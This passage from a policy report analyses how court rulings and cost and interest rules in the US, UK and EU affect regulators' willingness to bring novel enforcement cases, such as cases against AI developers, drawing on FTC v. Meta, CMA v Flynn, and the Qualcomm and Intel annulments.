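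The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). It said the fines differed from the SEC's penalties because the carriers had no legal duty to pay them. If a carrier refuses to pay, the FCC can only refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. The government must then prove its case again to a jury, which ignores the FCC's findings. In the meantime, the FCC cannot charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the carrier in other proceedings.

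The FCC won, but the ruling may weaken its position in later cases. A company can pay a fine and go to an appeals court, which defers to the FCC on the facts, or it can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse. It also points out that the Justice Department could decline to sue because of its own budget or priorities, even if the agency has found a breach. An agency with a novel theory would then also have to convince the Justice Department that the case was worth the risk.

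At least eleven other federal statutes work similarly, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. They should survive *Jarkesy* for the same reason as the FCC's. Congress could copy this design in a law on AI. The agency could then investigate and propose a penalty, but any company willing to wait could have a court decide the case instead.

### Presidential control of the FTC

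The Supreme Court also changed who controls the agencies. Since 1914, the FTC has had five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without relying on any of those grounds. On 29 June 2026, the court upheld the dismissal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

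According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will. A president can therefore remove commissioners for supporting a case against an AI developer, or replace those who are afraid of losing one. The ruling makes an agency's willingness to take risks depend more on the White House and less on its own caution. It also makes long cases less secure, because a new president can replace the people who started them.

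### FTC v. Meta

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, and the presidency changed hands twice before the case reached judgment. The agency claimed that Facebook had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 instead of competing with them, and it wanted to undo both purchases. Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* notes that the FTC had reviewed both deals at the time and chosen not to challenge them.

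The case depended on how the court defined the market. The FTC said Facebook and Instagram belonged to a market for "personal social networking", where people keep up with friends and family, and that their only rivals were Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. If those two were in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

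Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not adequately supported its figures for Facebook's market share. The FTC filed a more detailed version that August, and the judge allowed it to proceed in January 2022. The trial began in April 2025 and lasted six weeks.

By then, Facebook and Instagram had changed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time watching videos, many from strangers recommended by an algorithm. He also found that when an app was unavailable, for example during Meta's 2021 outage or after India banned TikTok, users moved between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube, which suggested that they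 saw them as substitutes.

Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He held that Section 13(b) required the FTC to prove a current or imminent violation, so the FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of judgment. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) calls this point critical to the decision. The FTC did not prove that its narrow market still existed, and Boasberg did not need to decide whether Meta had been a monopolist in 2012 or 2014.

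The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. Observers expected it to be difficult (Koenig's *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (2026)). The FTC argues that the judge should have assessed the power Meta had when the agency sued. It was still pressing that argument in October 2026 (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)). No ruling appears to have come out by early December.

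Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia support the FTC. In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), they argue that Boasberg's approach rewards delay, because a company can escape liability if the market changes before trial. They add that a company could hand over new data when its market share falls and withhold data when the share rises. The states want courts to decide first whether there was a violation, using the facts at the time of the complaint, and then consider what remedy suits the present market.

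There is also a good argument for Boasberg's approach. An injunction is meant to stop present or future harm, and breaking up a company that no longer has a monopoly might do little for consumers. A different date would not guarantee the FTC a win either. TikTok had been in the United States since 2018, so the agency would still have to show that TikTok was outside the market in 2020.

If other courts follow Boasberg, delay could reduce an agency's chance of winning as well as the present value of a win. In the Meta case, five years of change made the FTC's theory harder to prove. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in five years. An agency that claimed a developer dominated the market for chatbots might have to prove that claim at trial for products that did not exist when it sued.

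### What binds state attorneys general

Most of these rulings interpret federal statutes or constitutional provisions that do not apply to state attorneys general suing in their own courts.

| Ruling | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on state attorneys general in state court |
|---|---|---|
| *Loper Bright* | Judges decide what federal statutes mean | None on state law, as each state has its own rules on deference |
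| *AMG* | FTC cannot get refunds under Section 13(b) | None, because state laws set their own remedies |
| *Axon* | Companies can challenge an agency's structure early | Very little, because the state is already in court |
| *Jarkesy* | Some penalties require a jury | None, because the Seventh Amendment covers only federal courts |
| *Slaughter* | President can remove commissioners | None, and voters elect most attorneys general |
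| *Meta* | FTC may have to prove a current violation | None on claims under state law |

Jury rights under state constitutions vary. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws on which the state bases its case against OpenAI. A judge can therefore decide both the facts and the penalty in such cases.

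State attorneys general have less of an advantage when they sue in federal court under federal competition law. They sue under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, a different statute from the FTC's, and their brief lists six federal appeals courts that assessed a defendant's market power using facts from before or around the time of the complaint. But delay can still defeat them. Dozens of states sued Facebook over Instagram and WhatsApp in December 2020, alongside the FTC. Boasberg dismissed their case because they had waited too long after the purchases, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. That time limit does not normally apply to the federal government, so the FTC's case continued without them.

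A state also risks less than a federal agency when it tries a new legal theory under its own law. If California's courts reject a claim about AI agents, the ruling does not bind judges in New York or Texas, where another attorney general can bring a similar case. If the FTC loses in a federal appeals court, the ruling can restrict the agency across several states, and a loss in the Supreme Court restricts it nationwide.

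## Who pays when a British regulator loses

The phenytoin case also led to the main British ruling on whether a regulator that loses an appeal must pay the company's legal costs. After Pfizer and Flynn first got the CMA's decision set aside in 2018, they asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to make the agency pay their costs. The tribunal ordered it to pay part of them in 2019, the Court of Appeal overturned that order in 2020, and the UK Supreme Court restored it in May 2022.

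Rule 104 of the tribunal's rules lets it make any costs order "it thinks fit". The rule lists matters the tribunal may consider, such as the parties' conduct, how far each succeeded, any offers to settle and whether the costs were reasonable. It does not set out who should normally pay, whereas the general rule in the High Court is that the loser pays.

The tribunal therefore developed its own practice for Competition Act appeals, and from 2006 its starting point was that the loser pays the winner's costs. In 2011, it applied this to appeals by recruitment agencies that had won large reductions in their fines for price-fixing. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, wanted protection from costs in appeals that were only about the size of a fine. The tribunal refused, and added that it would be a good thing if the risk of costs deterred the OFT from imposing excessive fines.

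### How the tribunal divided the bill

Pfizer claimed £4.7 million in costs and Flynn £3.1 million, while the CMA had spent £1.9 million defending the two appeals. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Costs)* (2019) first disallowed £621,000 that Pfizer and £103,000 that Flynn had spent before the CMA issued its decision, because a company under investigation pays its own costs until then. It also cut £300,000 from the fees of Pfizer's economists, who had charged almost £700,000, compared with about £400,000 for Flynn's three experts together and a similar sum for the CMA's one.

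The companies had won on abuse but lost on dominance. The tribunal estimated that two thirds of the costs related to abuse and one third to dominance. It awarded each company two thirds of its allowable costs, then subtracted half of what the CMA had spent on dominance.

| | Pfizer | Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | £4.7m | £3.1m |
| Allowable for the main appeal | £3.8m | £2.8m |
| Share awarded | 58% | 55% |
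| Maximum payment | £2.22m | £1.54m |

Flynn's allowable costs exclude £185,000 that it spent on a failed attempt to suspend the CMA's order to cut its prices. The tribunal ordered Flynn to pay the CMA's costs for that application.

The two awards came to £3.76 million, about twice what the CMA had spent on its own defence but less than half of what the companies had claimed. That was the maximum, and a court official still had to check the bills. The tribunal expected further large reductions because it thought the companies had spent too much. It ordered first payments of only £450,000 and postponed those until the Court of Appeal had ruled on the main case.

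### The cases that protected public bodies

The CMA appealed, relying on a series of cases that began with *Booth* (2000), a dispute over a private hire driver's licence. Bradford's council had refused to renew the licence, and magistrates found the refusal wrong and made the council pay the driver's costs. The council argued that it should never have to pay if it had acted reasonably. Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected this, but he told magistrates to consider both the financial harm to the winner and the need for public bodies to make and defend reasonable decisions "without fear of exposure to undue financial prejudice".

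Later judges gave more weight to the risk that costs orders would deter public bodies from doing their work. In *Baxendale-Walker* (2007), the Law Society had prosecuted a solicitor on two charges of misconduct. The disciplinary tribunal suspended him for three years on the charge he admitted, dismissed the other, and ordered the Law Society to pay 30% of his costs. The Court of Appeal held that this order was wrong, because making the Law Society pay simply for losing might have a chilling effect on its work. In *Perinpanathan* (2010), police at Heathrow had seized more than £150,000 in cash from a 15-year-old girl, suspecting that it was for terrorism. Magistrates accepted her mother's evidence that the money had a lawful purpose, but the mother could not recover her costs from the police.

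The Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to the Competition Appeal Tribunal in 2018. Ofcom had lost a case to BT over how it defined a telecoms market. The tribunal had excluded a minority of BT's costs and ordered Ofcom to pay half of the rest. The Court of Appeal told the tribunal to reconsider that order, but BT then withdrew its claim for costs, so the tribunal never decided what the starting point should be.

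In the Court of Appeal's *CMA v Flynn* (2020), Lord Justice Lewison applied the same approach to competition fines. He held that a regulator acting purely as a regulator should not normally have to pay the other side's costs just because it lost. Unreasonable conduct or serious financial hardship for the company could justify a costs order, and the CMA's decision to use a small or medium-sized business as a test case might too.

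Pfizer and Flynn argued that a different rule should apply because the penalties were large and almost criminal. Lewison replied that losing a licence could hurt a sole trader just as badly. He also pointed out that a company acquitted in a criminal court cannot recover its defence costs.

### Why the Supreme Court restored the order

In *Competition and Markets Authority v Flynn Pharma Ltd and another* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that public bodies have no general protection from costs orders when they lose. A court must take seriously the risk that such orders will have a chilling effect, but it cannot assume that the risk exists merely because the loser is a public body. The risk depends on the body and the kind of decision it is defending, and the tribunal that regularly hears such cases is best placed to assess it.

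Lady Rose distinguished the CMA from the bodies in the earlier judgments partly because of the number of cases each brought. The CMA issued eight infringement decisions in the financial year 2020–21. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which now prosecutes solicitors in England and Wales, told the court that it brought 120 to 130 prosecutions a year.

The CMA's funding mattered more. The agency collects competition fines for the Treasury. Before handing them over, it could deduct its unrecovered spending on outside lawyers and experts, along with any costs a court had ordered it to pay. In 2020–21, it deducted just over £2 million from £56.7 million of fines and reported no net spending on litigation. Lady Rose concluded that a costs order would not affect the CMA's finances as long as some of its fines stood. This means that λ in the earlier formula, the share of the company's costs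 that comes out of the agency's own budget, is close to zero.

She also thought the arrangement gave the CMA a reason to pursue large companies, because fines rise with turnover, even though these companies are more likely to appeal and spend more when they do.

Another reason was fairness to companies, which bear the full cost of an investigation even if the CMA finds nothing wrong. The phenytoin investigation took more than three years, and the CMA could use that time to test its case. Lady Rose thought the CMA should face the discipline of paying costs if its decision then failed on appeal. She cited judicial review cases in which judges had said that the risk of paying costs leads government departments to make better decisions and be more realistic about which ones to defend.

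She also noted that the tribunal often cuts costs claims heavily. Tesco claimed £1.5 million after successfully challenging a report on the grocery market, and the tribunal awarded it £342,000, using the regulator's own spending as a benchmark. In a group of appeals about bid-rigging in construction, the tribunal capped recovery at £200,000 per company. Cuts like these can affect which cases an agency chooses to bring. If the tribunal reduced the £6 million costs order in the earlier invented example by as much as it reduced Pfizer's and Flynn's claims, the agency would need a 45% chance of winning to break even, instead of 53%.

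### The evidence of a chilling effect

The agencies relied more on argument than on evidence. The most specific account dates from 2002, when the Director General of Fair Trading, then the main enforcer of competition law, faced a costs claim. He said the risk of paying might influence whether he handled a marginal case by formal decision or informally. That would be a loss in a novel case, because an informal solution leaves the legal question unanswered.

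Regulators' later statements about costs were weaker. In the recruitment agencies' case, the OFT did not claim that costs deterred it from finding breaches. In the phenytoin case, the CMA told the Competition Appeal Tribunal that fear of costs would discourage authorities from standing by their decisions, especially authorities that could choose whether to act at all. Pfizer replied that the CMA had worked under the loser-pays rule for years with no apparent chilling effect. City AM's *UK competitions watchdog told to cover pharma firms’ costs after investigation failed* reports that the CMA continued to argue that watchdogs would become more cautious even where they had acted reasonably.

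Ofcom and the SRA supported the CMA in the Supreme Court. The tribunal had already worried, in a 2005 dispute between BT and Vodafone, that a costs order would make Ofcom more willing to compromise with powerful companies. The SRA's concern was partly about money, because solicitors' fees pay for most of its work and the profession has to cover any costs that the SRA cannot recover from the people it prosecutes.

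In her judgment, Lady Rose did not mention any investigation that an agency had dropped because of costs. She observed that the risk of paying costs did not seem to have stopped the CMA from pursuing major companies, since it had recently opened cases against Google and Apple. This is also limited evidence, because an agency can investigate Google and still avoid the riskiest legal theory against it. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Arnold had admitted that the judges' decisions on this subject were not "evidence-based" and suggested that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, might look at it.

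Comparing Scotland with England could help show whether costs orders deter regulators. If they do, the Law Society of Scotland should be more reluctant than the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) to prosecute doubtful cases, after allowing for other differences between the two systems. The tribunal that disciplines Scottish solicitors has ordered the Law Society to pay costs when a prosecution fails, while its English counterpart usually does not order the SRA to pay. Lady Rose described the Scottish practice but did not compare the two regulators' willingness to prosecute.

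### What fine income does not cover

The CMA's arrangement with the Treasury protects its budget for outside lawyers and costs orders, but does not cover the salaries of its own lawyers and economists, who could have worked on something else. The CMA can recover money for their time only if it wins, though it may then recover more than they cost. In a case against the golf club maker Ping, it charged hourly rates 145% above what its staff cost, and the tribunal allowed this because working out the exact figure would have taken too much effort.

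Income from fines cannot repair an agency's reputation either. A costs ruling may even add to the damage, because the tribunal publishes its reasons and may criticise the agency again. An official who fears such criticism has much the same reason for caution whoever pays the costs. The Supreme Court's reasoning on funding therefore answers the argument about money but not the broader argument that losing makes agencies timid.

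The arrangement also depends on the CMA continuing to collect fines. The CMA looks likely to do so for now, since its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* reports about £200 million in recent competition penalties, although companies can delay payment by appealing. A regulator with a similar arrangement would have less protection when it first used a new power, because it would have no earlier fines to draw on. The arrangement may also make cases that end in a fine more attractive than those that end in a promise to change conduct, which bring in no money.

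Two of Lady Rose's reasons are in some tension, because the more completely the arrangement prevents a chilling effect, the less discipline a costs order imposes. If fines reimburse the CMA for every costs order, it is not obvious how paying disciplines it. The Treasury receives less money and may ask why, and a costs hearing draws attention to arguments the agency should have dropped. These pressures probably have some effect, but less than a bill the CMA had to pay from its own budget.

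### The second phenytoin appeal

The tribunal applied the restored rule to the same companies in March 2025, after replacing the CMA's second decision with its own finding of a breach. The CMA asked for its costs, which it put at about £3.4 million, arguing that it had won in substance. Pfizer and Flynn said they had won, because most of their work had gone into attacking a decision that the tribunal rejected.

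The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Reasoned Order (Costs)* (2025) left each side to pay its own costs. The tribunal said that in an infringement case the regulator's reasoning matters more than the result, because other companies use it as a guide to what they may do. The CMA could not recover its costs because the tribunal had reached the same outcome for different reasons. The companies could not recover theirs either, because they had also argued that there was no infringement.

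An agency can therefore be right about a company's conduct and still have to pay its own legal costs. This is a particular risk with a new theory, because the tribunal may find the conduct unlawful for reasons of its own. In June 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected much of the criticism on which the tribunal had based its costs order, which strengthens the CMA's claim to recover its costs.

### Appeals that companies might not bring

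Companies say that protecting regulators from costs orders has a chilling effect on appeals. A company that could not recover its costs even if it won may accept a bad decision because appealing would cost more than the fine. Pfizer made this argument to the tribunal, and two pharmaceutical trade associations supported the companies in the Supreme Court.

The Court of Appeal's approach would have made the CMA almost immune from costs when it lost. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons thought this meant "tails I win, heads I win", because the agency could still have claimed costs when it won. But the court had left the tribunal free to stop the CMA from recovering costs as well. The CMA's claims can be large. After five drug companies failed to overturn findings against them over the antidepressant paroxetine, the tribunal awarded the agency about three quarters of the nearly £3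 million it had asked for.

The argument is not very convincing for a company like Pfizer. It could have recovered at most £2.2 million in 2019, less than 3% of the £84.2 million fine it was fighting, so it would almost certainly have appealed under either rule. But a small AI company that had to spend £500,000 to overturn a £400,000 fine would be better off paying the fine unless it could recover at least £100,000 of its costs.

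A loser-pays rule can also deter small companies from challenging a regulator's decision, because they must pay the regulator's costs if they lose. The Director General of Fair Trading made this point in 2002, after insurance brokers challenged his decision to clear an industry body's rules. Small newspapers might hesitate to challenge a CMA decision that cleared an AI developer for the same reason. The tribunal can consider a party's resources when it decides on costs, but a small company cannot know in advance how generous the tribunal will be.

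### Other British courts and tribunals

The *Flynn* judgment left in place the protection from costs that regulators already had outside competition cases. The SRA still does not normally pay the other side's costs when it loses a properly brought disciplinary case, as New Law Journal (2022) reported. It can usually recover its own costs from the solicitor when it wins, so solicitors face the kind of one-sided rule companies objected to in competition cases.

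Many British tribunals avoid the problem by leaving each side to pay its own lawyers. In the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against many kinds of official decision, a party generally pays the other side's costs only if it has acted unreasonably. This rule is meant to avoid frightening people away from tribunals. It applies to appeals against the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. A company that overturned a privacy fine because the Commissioner had misread the law in good faith would normally recover none of its costs.

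The Upper Tribunal takes a similar approach to decisions by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The tribunal can order costs if a party behaves unreasonably during the case or if the FCA's original decision was unreasonable. A decision can be wrong without being unreasonable, so the FCA has considerable protection from costs orders when it tests a new legal theory.

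Judicial review in the High Court gives regulators much less protection from costs. The loser normally pays, and judges have repeatedly held that this applies equally to public bodies. In 2012, Lord Neuberger, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that protecting people from wrongs by the state was as important as enforcing their private rights.

The Information Commissioner can also use some of the money from privacy fines to pay for litigation. All of that money used to go to the government. In June 2022, three weeks after the Supreme Court's judgment, the Commissioner announced an agreement to keep up to £7.5 million a year. It can pay only for specific costs that the government has agreed in advance, and external auditors check the spending. The rest of the money from fines still goes to the Treasury.

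The Commissioner benefits mainly from help with the office's own legal bills, because the First-tier Tribunal rarely orders it to pay a company's. A single appeal by a large AI developer could use up a good part of the £7.5 million if it reached the higher courts. The FCA has a broader power to deduct its enforcement costs from the fines it collects before passing on the rest.

### The rule an AI case would meet

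An AI developer's chance of recovering its costs would depend on which regulator acted and which power it used.

| Decision | Who hears the challenge | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|
| CMA fine for a competition breach | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Loser pays, often with large deductions |
| CMA rules for the largest digital companies | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Probably loser pays |
| Information Commissioner's fine or order | First-tier Tribunal | Each side pays its own costs |
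| FCA fine | Upper Tribunal | Each side pays its own costs |
| Ofcom fine under the Online Safety Act | Upper Tribunal | Probably each side pays its own costs |
| Regulator's decision with no separate appeal route | High Court | Loser pays |

Who pays is less certain under the CMA's digital rules because the regime is new. In challenges to the CMA's market investigations, which use the same standard of review, the tribunal has generally expected the loser to pay the winner's costs. But it has often made no order for costs when Ofcom lost telecoms appeals, partly because telecoms companies deal with their regulator constantly and can treat legal costs as part of doing business. The CMA could make the same argument about a developer that has to follow its digital rules every day.

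Ofcom's exposure to costs under the Online Safety Act is also unsettled. When a company contests a fine, the Upper Tribunal will apply judicial review principles, but the case will formally be an appeal, and the tribunal's general rules allow costs orders in appeals only in limited circumstances. If a company challenges Ofcom's methods in the High Court, as Meta did over the penalty rules, the loser usually pays.

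Two agencies could therefore face very different financial risks for investigating the same conduct. Suppose a developer trained a model on newspaper articles that contained personal information. If the CMA fined the developer for abusing a dominant position and lost the appeal, it could owe the developer millions of pounds in legal costs, which it would probably take from other companies' fines. If the Information Commissioner instead fined the developer for misusing the personal information and lost the appeal, the developer would normally pay its own legal costs.

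Regulators are best protected from paying the other side's costs at the first stage. In 2008, the Privy Council, which hears appeals from vets facing discipline, ordered the vets' regulator to pay the costs of a successful appeal, and held that the *Booth* approach did not apply to appeals at that level. The Court of Appeal also normally makes the loser pay, though it can limit the amount in cases that began in a tribunal where each side pays its own costs. A novel AI case is more likely than most to reach the Court of Appeal, because the parties will want a higher court to settle the law. The Information Commissioner's risk of paying the developer's costs might therefore rise from almost none at the start of a case to substantial by the end.

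## Costs, interest and sanctions in the EU, the United States and Australia

What a regulator pays when it loses varies even more between countries than between British tribunals. The European Commission had to pay less than €800,000 of Qualcomm's legal costs after the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker. It paid more than €515 million in interest after the same court annulled the first fine on Intel. An American agency that loses to a large company usually owes it almost nothing, unless the agency misled the court. Australian regulators face a rule close to the one the UK Supreme Court restored in *Flynn*.

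### Legal costs in the EU courts

In the EU courts, the loser normally pays the winner's costs if the winner asks for them. If each side wins in part, the judges can divide the costs or have each side pay its own. The judgment settles only who pays, and the parties then try to agree on the amount. If they can't agree, the court sets the amount, and neither side can appeal that decision.

A company can recover only expenses "necessarily incurred" for the court proceedings, which excludes everything it spent during the Commission's investigation. The court considers how difficult and important the case was, how much money was at stake and how many hours of work the case objectively required. In principle it allows the fees of one lawyer, although a complex case can justify more. It does not allow fees for time lawyers spend coordinating with each other.

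Qualcomm first asked the Commission for €14.4 million, then reduced its claim to €12 million. The Commission thought €405,315 was enough. The General Court settled the dispute in February 2024:

| Item | Claimed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Main law firm | €11,234,579 | €750,000 |
| American law firm | €302,658 | €0 |
| Economists | €480,612 | €30,000 |
| Travel and hearing expenses | €23,907 | €5,858 |
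| Total | €12,041,756 | €785,858 |

Qualcomm's main law firm had billed for more than 16,400 hours by 19 people, at rates of up to $1,515 an hour. The General Court of the European Union calculated in *Order of the General Court (Second Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2024) that the €3.4 million claimed for drafting the application alone would pay for 850 eight-hour days at €500 an hour. The judges allowed 1,800 hours for the whole case, which works out at about €417 an hour. They rejected the American firm's fees because its work concerned proceedings in the United States, even though Qualcomm had used those proceedings to obtain evidence for its EU case. They also disallowed the cost of a rented printer and a hotel night after the hearing.

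Qualcomm was partly responsible for this result because it had blacked out the descriptions of its advisers' work, so the judges could not tell what the advisers had done (Crofts, 2024, *Qualcomm gets EUR786,000 in legal costs from EU over antitrust court victory*). The court said it had to be strict with a claim it could not check. A company with clearer invoices would probably recover more. But the judges also called hourly rates above $1,000 "manifestly excessive", so the court is likely to make large cuts even to a well-documented claim for an expensive firm's fees.

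Qualcomm recovered 6.5% of the legal costs it claimed, whereas the British tribunal's 2019 order allowed Pfizer up to 47%. If a court awarded the developer in the earlier invented example 6.5% of its £6 million costs, the agency would owe £390,000 after a defeat. The agency would then need a 36% chance of winning to break even, compared with 34% if it owed nothing. Legal costs of this size give the Commission little reason to avoid a novel case.

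### Interest on annulled fines

The Commission can owe far more in interest. Under the EU's financial rules, published by the Council of the European Union, a company that challenges a fine must pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. If the company has paid and then wins, the Commission must return the money with interest. A company that gave a guarantee gets it back but cannot claim interest, because it made no payment.

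The Commission used to resist paying this interest. It had fined Printeos, a Spanish envelope maker, about €4.7 million for taking part in a cartel. The General Court annulled the fine because the Commission had not explained its calculation adequately. The Commission returned the money but refused to add interest, and Printeos sued for it. In 2021, the Court of Justice confirmed that the company was entitled to interest from the day it paid the fine.

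Deutsche Telekom's case shows how the calculation works. In 2014, the Commission fined the company €31 million for abusing its position in the Slovak broadband market. Deutsche Telekom paid on 16 January 2015 and appealed. The General Court reduced the fine by €12,039,019, which the Commission repaid on 19 February 2019, after 1,495 days. The interest rate was 3.55%, made up of the European Central Bank's main lending rate of 0.05% in January 2015 plus 3.5 percentage points:

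€12,039,019 × 3.55% × 1,495/365 ≈ €1.75 million

Deutsche Telekom had sought a larger sum, based on the return it usually earned on its capital, arguing that it could have invested the money in its business. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-610/19 Deutsche Telekom v Commission* (2022) rejected that claim because the company had not shown that it gave up any specific project. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it claimed the profits it might have made by spending the money on data centres.

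The Commission argued that interest would make fines less of a deterrent, and that it had earned nothing on the money while holding it. The judges replied that the duty to pay interest should encourage the Commission to take particular care before imposing a fine. The Commission appealed and lost again in June 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-221/22 P* (2024) that the Commission owes the interest even if its investments returned nothing or lost money. The company does not have to prove that it suffered a loss, as the General Court of the European Union repeated in *Judgment of the General Court (Third Chamber) 15 July 2026* (2026).

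The interest becomes much larger when a large fine stays under appeal for many years. Intel had paid its €1.06 billion fine long before the General Court annulled it in 2022, and it sued for €593 million in interest. The Commission paid €515.5 million on 6 November 2024, according to a written answer by the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, reported by PYMNTS. Intel then dropped its two lawsuits (Crofts, 2025, *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest*).

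The interest came to almost half the original fine and more than twice the €237.1 million that remained of the replacement fine after December 2025. Even if Intel pays that fine in full, it will have received about €278 million more from the EU than it paid in fines. The EU's net loss is less than €278 million because the Commission could invest Intel's money while holding it.

EU legislators have since lowered the interest rate to 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate. Suppose the Commission fined an AI developer €500 million when the central bank's rate was 2%, and the court annulled the fine five years after the developer had paid. At 3.5% a year, the Commission would owe €87.5 million in interest. Under the older formula, it would have owed €137.5 million.

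Interest therefore makes it riskier to impose a large fine than to test a new legal theory. The Commission can reduce this risk by fining less, or not at all, the first time it uses a theory. In 2014, for example, it found that Motorola had broken competition law by seeking a court order against Apple over a patent essential to a phone standard, but it imposed no fine because the EU courts had not yet ruled on the question and national courts disagreed about it. Other companies could still use the decision as a guide, although a decision without a fine gives a wealthy company less reason to obey the law before a regulator acts.

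### Who pays the interest

Provisional payments do not enter the EU budget until the appeals are over, so the Commission cannot spend a fine it may have to return. The interest was harder to fund. In 2022, the Commission expected it might owe €85 million over two years. According to the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Financial Regulation* (2022), the money would have had to come from the part of the budget that pays for EU administration, which inflation had already stretched.

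Legislators allowed the Commission to subtract the interest from the EU's revenue instead. The cost now falls on the EU budget as a whole and ultimately on the member states that finance most of it. The officials who bring competition cases do not lose staff or money for investigations when a court annuls a fine. In the earlier formula, λ is close to zero for interest, as it is for the CMA's costs orders.

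This arrangement lasts only until the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, according to a joint statement in the European Parliament's *Financial rules applicable to the general budget of the Union (recast)* (2024). The EU institutions have agreed to look for a permanent solution, and they may change the interest rate again. The first court judgments on AI Act fines are unlikely to come before the arrangement ends, so nobody yet knows which part of the budget the interest would come from if the Commission lost.

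The Commission also faces political pressure over annulled fines. When two parliamentary committees supported the 2022 change, their lead members called on the Commission to learn from its defeats and reduce the risk of further annulments. That pressure could improve investigations or make officials avoid difficult cases. The committees did not say which cases the Commission should have handled differently.

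### The American rule

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The loser may also have to pay for items such as transcripts and copying, but these costs are small in a case between an agency and a technology company. Federal agencies are further protected because nobody can recover money from the federal government without Congress's consent.

Congress gave limited consent to fee awards against the federal government in the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980. Under the Act's main provision, a federal agency that loses to a small party in court must pay that party's legal fees unless the agency shows that its position was "substantially justified" or that special circumstances would make an award unfair. A similar provision covers cases that agencies decide themselves.

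The Supreme Court explained in *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) that the government's position must have had a reasonable basis in law and fact but need not have been correct. An agency can therefore lose without owing fees. This test gives a novel case some protection, because an agency may have good reasons for its reading of a law that no court has interpreted. It gives less protection if the wording of the statute plainly contradicts the agency, or if the evidence never supported the accusation.

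Large AI companies cannot use this provision. A business qualifies only if its net worth was no more than $7 million and it had no more than 500 employees when the lawsuit began, and a frontier developer is far above both limits. Even a start-up with 20 employees would not qualify if it had few debts and still had most of a $20 million investment in the bank. For individuals, the limit is a net worth of $2 million.

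The Act also normally caps the lawyers' fees a successful company can recover at $125 an hour, although courts can raise the cap for inflation or for special factors such as a shortage of qualified lawyers. The agency pays the award from its own funds, so λ is 1. A federal agency faces a greater costs risk when it sues a small AI company than when it sues one worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is almost the reverse of the CMA's position.

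The Act applies only to the federal government, so it would not help OpenAI recover its legal costs from California, for example, even if OpenAI were small enough to qualify.

Large companies can recover fees under another part of the Act, which has no limit on company size. It makes the federal government liable for fees in the same circumstances as other litigants, and American courts have long ordered litigants who act in bad faith to pay their opponents' fees. Two financial regulators recently had to pay large awards because they had misled judges.

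### SEC v. DEBT Box

On 26 July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Digital Licensing, a Utah cryptocurrency company that traded as DEBT Box. The SEC accused it of defrauding investors of nearly $50 million by selling them licences for software that supposedly mined digital assets. The SEC filed its complaint under seal and asked for an emergency order without the defendants present, according to the US District Court for the District of Utah's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing Inc* (2024). The judge froze their assets and appointed a receiver to take control.

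The SEC told the court that the company was trying to move its assets overseas. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency later admitted it had no proof of overseas transfers and had inferred them from a YouTube video by one of the defendants. The agency said its lawyers had made mistakes but had not acted in bad faith, and it offered to train them.

Chief Judge Robert Shelby disagreed, finding in March 2024 that the SEC had deliberately repeated falsehoods and committed a "gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress", as quoted in Reuters' *US Judge Criticizes SEC for "Gross Abuse" of Power*. He ordered the agency to pay the fees and costs that the emergency order had caused. He also refused the SEC's request to drop the case while keeping the right to sue again, according to Fortune.

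That May, he set the payment at about $1.8 million and dismissed the case, as International Business Times' *Judge Orders SEC To Pay $1.8 Million* reported. The award did not cover everything the defendants had spent on the lawsuit.

### CFTC v. Traders Global

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates trading in futures and some currency products, made a similar mistake in a case against Traders Global. The company ran a trading business called My Forex Funds. The CFTC obtained a freeze on the assets of Traders Global and its chief executive, partly by misdescribing a transfer of 31.55 million Canadian dollars.

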